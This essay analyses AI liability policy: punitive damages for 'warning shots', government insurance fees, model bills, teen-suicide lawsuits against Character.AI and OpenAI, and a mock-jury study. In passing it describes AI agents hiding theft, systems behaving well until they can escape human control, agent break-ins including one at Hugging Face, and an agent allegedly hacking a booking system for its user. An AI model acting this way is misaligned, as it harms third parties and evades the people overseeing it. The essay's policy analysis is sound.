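| How often a linked case occurs | Linked cases per catastrophe | Punitive damages per case | Within $10 billion of insurance? |
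|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 5,000 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Once in 100 years | 1,000 | $10 billion | Just |
| Once in 1,000 years | 100 | $100 billion | No |

At $100 billion a case, the punitive damages may be too large to collect. Weil accepts this limit. He writes that with 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only 10 they are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. The scheme does nothing about a catastrophe that would come without warning, and in that case he would consider requiring approval before release.

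Several kinds of accident might be linked to the same catastrophe, some more closely than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the bill. The punitive damages in one plaintiff's case are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Here *N* is the expected uninsurable harm, $100 million for the year. *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is the total ordinary compensation the developer could have expected to owe for linked accidents. If the only linked accident does $10 million of harm once in 20 years, *CT* is $500,000 a year, and *S* is again $2 billion.

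The last term is a weighting. *EP* measures how much the precautions that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. *EA* is the average *EP* across all linked accidents. If halving one kind of accident would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1, and if it would cut that risk by only 5 percent, *EP* is 0.1.

Suppose a developer can expect two accidents every 20 years, each doing $10 million of harm. In one, an agent steals money and hides the theft, with an *EP* of 1. In the other, a chatbot gives wrong doses, with an *EP* of 0.1. Without weighting by *EP*, the developer would pay $1 billion in damages for each accident. With it, the developer would pay about $1.8 billion for the theft and about $180 million for the dosing error. The expected payment is still $100 million a year, but the developer has much more reason to prevent deception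 by agents than dosing errors.

Courts could easily misapply the formula. Weil suggests that they could estimate *CT* from the harm a system has actually done. In the example with one linked accident, that estimate would be $10 million instead of $500,000, and the punitive damages would fall to $100 million. The developer would pay that once in 20 years, an average of $5 million a year, which is a twentieth of what it should pay. The shortcut works only if at least one linked accident is almost certain.

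### Putting a number on the risk

The hardest quantity to estimate is *N*. Weil would have outside evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If the first chance is 1 in 100 and the second is 1 in 1,000, the combined chance is 1 in 100,000. The sum over the list is a minimum, because the evaluators may have left something out.

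Lists of possible AI disasters may leave out a great deal. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have not anticipated many of the risks from advanced AI, and that people tend to infer future dangers only from past experience. The paper proposes generating and refining disaster scenarios systematically, which would lengthen these lists but could not show that they were complete.

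Weil is not troubled by disagreement among experts. In the AXRP interview he says that juries need not get the number right each time, as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. But jury errors average out only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct punitive award is $2 billion, but nine juries in ten award no punitive damages and the tenth awards $20 billion. The average award is correct. If the developer and its insurers can pay only $10 billion, however, the average payment is $1 billion, and the developer has half the incentive that Weil intended.

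Trout (2024) raises four objections to the scheme in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Punitive damages of this kind would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. Accidents linked to a catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts would improvise their estimates of the risk and miss much of the available information. Finally, the damages would be such an indirect and noisy signal that companies might consider good lawyers a less risky investment than safety.

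The constitutional objection is serious. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the punitive damages in the example are 200 times the compensation. Weil could argue that the Court was thinking of damages as punishment, not as payment for a risk, but he would have to persuade judges before any developer changed its behaviour.

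Trout would have the government act as the insurer. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would pay a fee based on the risk, and the government would cover the losses from a catastrophe. In the example, the fee would be $100 million a year, and a developer that halved the risk would pay $50 million. The developer would know this saving in advance, without waiting for an accident, a lawsuit and a jury.

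To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the others would say, and would earn more if their own answer was more common than the group had predicted. For example, if the experts predicted that 10 percent of them would call a risk high and 25 percent did, those who called it high would receive a bonus. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to answer honestly would earn the most by doing the same. Developers have a reason to understate their own risks, so Trout suggests excluding a developer's answers when calculating its own fee and making most of the panel independent.

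Trout's fee has a clear advantage over punitive damages because it does not need warning shots. He also points out that the fees nuclear plants paid for government cover depended only on their maximum power output, so operators could not have lowered them by taking more care. But the questions in his survey have to be about particular disasters, so it could miss the same unanticipated dangers as Weil's evaluators. Trout says the survey method needs more testing.

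### What managers and lawyers would do

All these calculations assume that a company weighs a tiny chance of ruin as carefully as its other costs, but Ball doubts this. In Hyperdimensional, he writes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against extreme risks, because the costs are so large that managers tend to disregard them. He suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may be a long-term answer once people understand the risks better.

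Weil's scheme partly answers this objection by replacing a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin with a 1 in 20 chance of a $2 billion bill. But a manager who expects to leave within five years might ignore that too. An annual fee or insurance premium is harder to ignore because it is in this year's budget. Ball's point is therefore a stronger objection to Weil than to Trout.

Ramakrishnan objects to the strict liability in Weil's plan because, as Shavell found, a company that cannot pay in full has more reason to take care under negligence. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.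 Under negligence, choosing the safer release might help it persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy.

His second example is a developer with $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. The table lists the developer's choices and their costs, calculated from his figures.

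| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Cost to developer, strict liability | Cost to developer if a court accepts the programme as reasonable care | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | Not accepted | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

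Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, which costs it $60 million in total. If courts treat anything less than the advanced programme as negligent, it chooses the advanced one, which costs it $50 million. This supports Ramakrishnan. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, which is best for the public, the developer goes back to the basic one and accepts the risk of being sued, so the more demanding standard makes it less careful. The developer would need more than $30 billion of assets before the comprehensive programme became its cheapest choice.

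Negligence therefore helps most when adequate precautions cost little compared with what the developer could lose. When they don't, neither rule is enough without an advance payment, such as Trout's fee, or a legal requirement to take the precautions.

### Fewer warnings, same danger

A developer can avoid punitive damages for warning shots by making its systems safer overall or by preventing only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that companies might eliminate the warning shots without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He proposes giving heavy weight to how much the same precautions reduce both risks.

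The formula does offer some protection. If a developer makes linked cases half as frequent without reducing the catastrophic risk, the punitive damages in each case should double from $2 billion to $4 billion, so the developer saves only the ordinary compensation for the cases it prevents. But a court would have to notice that the cases had become rarer while the catastrophic risk had stayed the same. If juries kept awarding $2 billion, the developer would save $50 million a year. If it eliminated the cases completely, it would pay no punitive damages, however large the remaining risk.

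Weil himself describes the worst version of this, in which a system that understood its situation might behave well until it had the chance to escape human control. A developer that trained its models to stop visibly misbehaving could end up with such a system without ever having been held liable.

The scheme could also discourage testing. Ramakrishnan fears that ordinary lawsuits already do this, but the scheme's effect could be stronger. A developer's own evaluations would be some of the best evidence of *N*, so a worrying result could add billions to a later award.

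### Are the 2026 break-ins the cases Weil needs?

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, including the one at Hugging Face, look much like Weil's warning shots. A large developer could probably pay for any damage they caused. Better containment and monitoring should also reduce the risk of a far more destructive escape, so the weighting in Weil's formula would be high.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a smaller case from Australia. A man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, so he asked his AI agent to get him one. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another person off the list.

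If each large developer has about one such incident a year, the arithmetic favours Weil, because each case would have to include only $100 million, which any of these developers could pay. But that assumes every incident leads to a judgment, and some injured companies may not sue. Slabe points out that a company that does not sue may have recovered its losses privately, and that outsiders cannot tell. A company that hosts AI models may also choose not to sue so that it stays on good terms with the developers that use it. If only one incident in ten leads to a judgment, each judgment must include $1 billion.

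The fitness class also shows that compensation is a poor measure of how much an incident reveals about the danger. Suppose losing the place cost the person $20, and this was the only linked injury that the developer could have expected that year. Under the formula, that person would receive $100 million, five million times the loss. If a hacked company had also lost $1 million, the company would receive nearly all the money, even if the agent in the fitness case had behaved more alarmingly.

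The break-ins are good evidence that agents can cause small, visible harm before they cause a catastrophe, but some kinds of catastrophe may come without such warnings. For example, someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon may cause no earlier harm that a victim could sue over.

As Slabe notes, the strict liability in Weil's proposal would already make the developers pay for any damage in these incidents. Making them pay for it would not require a new theory of punitive damages.

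### A strict liability bill for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, alongside its product liability bill. This second bill would make developers of the largest general-purpose models strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Every such developer that contributed to the model could owe the full damages. Those that released open-weight models would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would exempt deployers and users from this liability, though not from other laws.

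The institute supports strict liability mainly because victims cannot prove what went wrong inside a developer's laboratory, as it explains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). That is a good reason to relieve victims of the burden of proof, but doing so does not make the developer able to pay. Like nuclear law, the bill imposes strict liability on one kind of company, but it has no compulsory insurance or industry pool. It also has no punitive damages for near misses. The bill would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face unless the agents disrupted critical infrastructure or did enormous damage.

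For a developer with $200 billion, the bill would work best when between 100 and about 20,000 people die. Within that range, each additional death would add about $10 million to what the developer owed. Above that range, the developer would already owe everything it had, so further deaths would not increase its losses.

The bill might also apply to accidents that aren't catastrophes, because it adds up deaths over any 12 months from all of a developer's models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could cause 100 separate deaths in a year through bad medical advice, even if it saved many more people. The developer would be strictly liable for those deaths, and Ramakrishnan's worry about models that refuse useful medical questions would fully apply. The older studies of medical devices are more relevant to these deaths than to the single disaster in the bill's title, because the deaths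 would be separate and countable.

An Illinois bill takes the opposite approach to harms of about the same size. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026, would protect developers from liability for such harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A negligent developer could meet those conditions. If an accident did $50 billion of harm, victims would receive full compensation under the institute's bill but might receive nothing under SB 3444. In the $10 trillion disaster, the institute's bill would give victims at most 2% of their losses.

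## How AI companies have responded to lawsuits so far

The injury lawsuits against AI companies so far mostly concern harm to one person at a time, as the medical device cases did. In two of the best known, parents sued after their teenage child's suicide. These cases give the first direct evidence of how AI developers respond to lawsuits, but that evidence consists of dates, company statements and one bankruptcy, so it is much weaker than the statistical work on older industries.

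### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them created by users. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). That October, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of his long and intimate conversations with the chatbots.

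In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design rather than to ideas the chatbots expressed, and she was not prepared at that stage to treat their output as protected speech. She also kept Google in the case, partly as the alleged supplier of a component. The ruling decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a lawsuit.

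The lawsuit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide ended without a jury verdict. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle on 7 January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies were also settling suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose any terms. Other developers learned that such a case can survive an early challenge, but not how much they might have to pay if they lost.

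On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A company can hardly design and test such changes in a day, so the work probably began before the filing, perhaps because the company expected a lawsuit.

The biggest change came a year later, on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day, and it said it would introduce age checks. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the decision to both lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers. The journalist Boyle quotes the company as attributing it to worrying news reports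 and questions from regulators.

The company didn't mention lawsuits in that explanation, but this is only weak evidence that they played no part in its decision. A defendant has good reason not to describe a safety measure as a response to a lawsuit, because the plaintiffs' lawyers could use that description against it.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, called the change a step in the right direction and said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. The Kentucky Attorney General, however, argues in the state's complaint against the company that it removed only one feature, and that a new one called Stories still let minors set up romantic and explicit scenarios between chatbots. Researchers who count safety announcements could therefore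 overstate how much safer a product has become.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, at 16. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods. Their claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

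OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. More families sued that month. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a series of lawsuits over young people who had been harmed or died, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most*. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and promised parental controls. It said it was speaking then because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. On 29 September it launched the controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager could not use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if OpenAI detected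 signs of possible self-harm.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for users aged 13 to 17. Its features include limits on harmful content, break reminders and alerts to parents about high-risk conversations, according to Pandey in *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards Amid Legal Pressure*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI would try to enrol young users automatically. Automatic enrolment matters because teenagers can easily avoid a safeguard by lying about their age if it relies on what they report.

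OpenAI released parental controls within five weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. This is compatible with Galasso and Luo's finding that medical device makers launched fewer products while people were suing them, because their study counted applications to sell new devices, whereas OpenAI added safeguards to a service it already ran. OpenAI's response is closer to their finding that defendants devoted more of their patents to safety during litigation.

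### Why the order of events proves little

Safety changes followed both lawsuits, but other pressures were building at the same time. The table covers the busiest nine weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August | Attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions warn AI companies about harm to children | Regulators |
| 26 August | The Raines sue, and OpenAI promises parental controls | Lawsuit and response |
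| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children | Regulators |
| 16 September | Bereaved parents testify in the Senate, and OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages | Legislature and response |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches parental controls | Response |
| 13 October | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | New law |
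| 28 October | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Legislature |
| 29 October | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chats for minors | Response |

Character.AI made its announcement five months after the *Garcia* ruling, 16 days after California's new law and one day after the Senate proposal. Any of these, or the press coverage, could have prompted the decision. The lawsuits also gave reporters documents to write about and gave senators witnesses, so they caused some of the pressure from politicians. Liability and regulation are also hard to separate here because California's law lets injured users sue.

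A difference-in-differences study would compare the defendants with similar companies that nobody had sued. Suppose that before the lawsuits every company added two safeguards for minors a year, and that afterwards the defendants added six and the others five. Because the other companies' rate rose by three without a lawsuit, the estimated effect of being sued would be one extra safeguard a year, rather than the defendants' full increase of four.

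Even that could be misleading, because companies that haven't been sued may add safeguards for fear of being next. Some of their increase of three would then also be an effect of liability. Galasso and Luo found a similar spillover in medical devices, where the defendants' rivals also filed fewer applications.

The companies whose products have hurt the most people also tend to be sued the most, and they would have the most reason to change even without lawsuits. To isolate the effect of lawsuits, researchers would need the risk of being sued to vary for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the products are, as it did when an FDA rule hid some device reports from lawyers. They would also need a consistent record of injuries, which AI still lacks, to check whether new safeguards work, because a safeguard may do nothing if teenagers can avoid it.

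Researchers could study a single company and compare its safeguards against a harm that had led to lawsuits, such as self-harm, with its safeguards against one that had attracted similar press coverage and political attention but few lawsuits. If the first group improved faster, liability would be a more convincing explanation for the improvement.

### Withdrawn products and a bankrupt startup

The end of open-ended chats for minors is the clearest case of an AI company withdrawing a product under legal pressure. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in *Raine*, from ChatGPT in February 2026, but it said it did so because few people still chose to use the model.

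AI companies have mostly limited who can use a feature instead of removing it. While OpenAI was adding protections for teenagers in October 2025, it still planned to let adults generate erotic content. In the implant cases, DuPont did not have the option of limiting who could use its product.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its finances point to a different main cause, which makes the bankruptcy weaker evidence that liability destroys startups.

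Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. From January to August 2026, computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month. Its best month's revenue would have covered little more than half of that. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal costs.

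Liability may still have hastened the failure. The company lost teenage customers when it restricted their use, and investors may have been reluctant to fund a defendant. It also stopped developing its own foundation models and adapted open-weight ones instead. That looks like a fall in innovation, but the chief executive presented it as a way to save on computing.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it also faced lawsuits over the deaths of young people but kept raising money. Koebler argues that most of Character.AI's cost problems are common to AI companies, and that the larger ones survive because they can attract new investment or use advertising revenue to pay for AI.

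Researchers cannot tell from one bankruptcy whether liability discourages people from founding companies. They would have to compare investment in startups making companion chatbots with investment in other consumer AI startups, before and after the *Garcia* ruling. They would also have to account for insurers starting to exclude AI from ordinary business policies at about the same time.

The bankruptcy also shows that a startup may have little left to pay injured people. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character.AI owed more than $50 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports winning bids of just over $32 million for its platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence to some of its intellectual property and certain legal claims. A court will consider the sales on 7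 and 8 December. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of most old debts, so anyone with an unpaid injury claim would have to share the proceeds with other creditors or pursue a richer defendant such as Google.

The platform's buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, will not receive any accounts belonging to users under 18, the group at the centre of the lawsuits. But again, liability may not be the reason, because dozens of state attorneys general had told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety.

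### How mock jurors divide the blame

*Garcia* ended in a settlement, so it did not show how a jury would divide responsibility between an AI company and other people. That division affects *H*, the company's average cost per injury. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors.

Each participant judged two of four short cases:

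- a fake kidnapping that relied on a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos;
- a man with kidney problems who followed an AI diet plan that a friend had given him;
- an author's manuscript that leaked after an editor put it into an AI system;
- an AI system that deleted business files belonging to someone who had ignored advice to make backups.

The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. They then divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. Next, the researchers explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and the participants divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how their percentages would translate into payments and could change them one last time.

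About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case, but they often did not transfer that blame to the company that supplied the system. Three participants gave the same first answer in the manuscript case, assigning 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The table applies their second answers to a $100,000 loss.

| What happened to the AI's share | Victim | Company | User | Company's bill if each side pays only its own share | Company's bill under joint and several liability if the user has no money |
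|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it went to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| All three took some, in proportion to their fault | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| The victim and user took it, plus some of the company's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If each side pays only its own share, the company owes $25,000 less under the third juror's answer than under the first juror's. The legal rule can make a bigger difference than that. Under the third juror's answer, joint and several liability raises what the company owes from $30,000 to $75,000, because the company also has to cover the user's share.

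Participants blamed the AI in 97 answers. In 71 of those (73 percent), some of the AI's blame moved to the victim or the user. That count includes people who just scaled up everyone's share, like the second juror in the table. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for scaling, the count fell to 26 (27 percent). Those 26 answers are better evidence that people actively shift blame away from the company, but they make up only about 7 percent of all answers in the main analysis.

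The experiment also tested rules under which a small change in blame can greatly change the payment. In some states, for example, a victim who is at least 50 percent at fault receives nothing. One participant in the file-deletion case assigned 50 percent of the blame to the victim, then reduced it to 49 percent after learning this rule. On a $100,000 loss, that change would raise what the company owed from zero to $31,000 if it paid only its own share.

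Such changes were rare. After participants learned about one of these thresholds, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 answers from people who had learned about rules without thresholds. Participants whose answers crossed a threshold tended to give a new argument about the facts without mentioning the money. If real juries behave similarly, they will rarely change their findings to help victims avoid a harsh rule, so companies' expected costs could differ considerably between states.

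Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would help victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim. They acknowledge that the rule could slow innovation at smaller companies but think stronger safety incentives would outweigh this. Their experiment did not measure either effect.

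The percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. Participants read a paragraph instead of hearing witnesses, and they did not deliberate. All had at least a bachelor's degree. Jurors might be much less willing to blame the victim when a child has died, and none of the cases involved a child's death. The researchers also wrote the kidnapping and diet cases so that the company had not contributed to the harm, and most participants accordingly gave it no blame.

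The experiment is still relevant to OpenAI's defence in *Raine*. If a jury found Adam's own use of ChatGPT partly at fault, California's rule would reduce his parents' compensation without eliminating it. How the jury divided the fault would directly change what OpenAI owed, though not what it had already spent on lawyers.

### Laws that could allow a measurement

Economists could test the effects of liability better with a change in the law than with the dates of individual lawsuits. The largest such change is the European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof too difficult. Companies liable for the same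 harm are liable jointly and severally.

Economists could compare AI products in Europe with those elsewhere, before and after the directive takes effect. But a developer that serves one model worldwide may improve it for everyone. If injuries then fell by 20 percent in both France and Canada, the comparison would show no effect, even if the directive had caused the entire drop. Researchers would learn more from things that differ by country, such as launch dates, available features and age checks. They would also have to separate the directive's effects from those of the EU's AI Act, whose safety rules are being phased in over the same period.

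The directive's exceptions may be more useful. It does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a business, so researchers could compare that software with commercial products. It covers injuries and damage to consumers' property but not purely financial losses, so they could also compare medical chatbots with financial ones.

A directive binds companies through national laws, so countries that pass theirs late would form a temporary comparison group. Governments also have some freedom to make companies pay for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time of sale. If only some governments do so, economists could test whether this liability discourages new products.

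The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and the European Parliament was split over AI liability rules in October 2026. Researchers can therefore base their plans on the product directive, but not on a second European law.

American laws and proposals could provide other comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Colorado law that, from January 2027, will divide fault between developers and deployers when certain automated systems contribute to illegal discrimination. New Jersey's Assembly bill A5607, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the draft CLAIM Act are still proposals.

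| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Comparison it could permit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Applies to products released after 9 December | Europe and elsewhere, or covered and exempt products | Developers may change a model worldwide |
| Colorado's law | In force from January 2027 | Automated decisions in Colorado and other states | Covers discrimination, not physical injury |
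| New Jersey's A5607 | Bill | New Jersey and neighbouring states | Few injuries in one state |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Bill | Products inside and outside its scope | Would apply to the whole country at once |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Products inside and outside its scope | Its scope could still change |

Comparing states may work less well for AI than it did for damage caps, because doctors practise in one state while a chatbot serves all of them. If a developer followed the strictest state's rule everywhere, the comparison would not show the rule's effect. The effect would be visible if the developer instead blocked some features in that state.

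Injuries in one state may also be too few to study. New Jersey has a little under 3 percent of the American population, so if a chatbot seriously injured 1,000 people a year nationwide, about 28 of them would live there. Chance alone could move that number between roughly 18 and 38 from one year to the next. A law that prevented a fifth of the injuries would lower the expected number to about 22, a drop that a researcher could not distinguish from chance.
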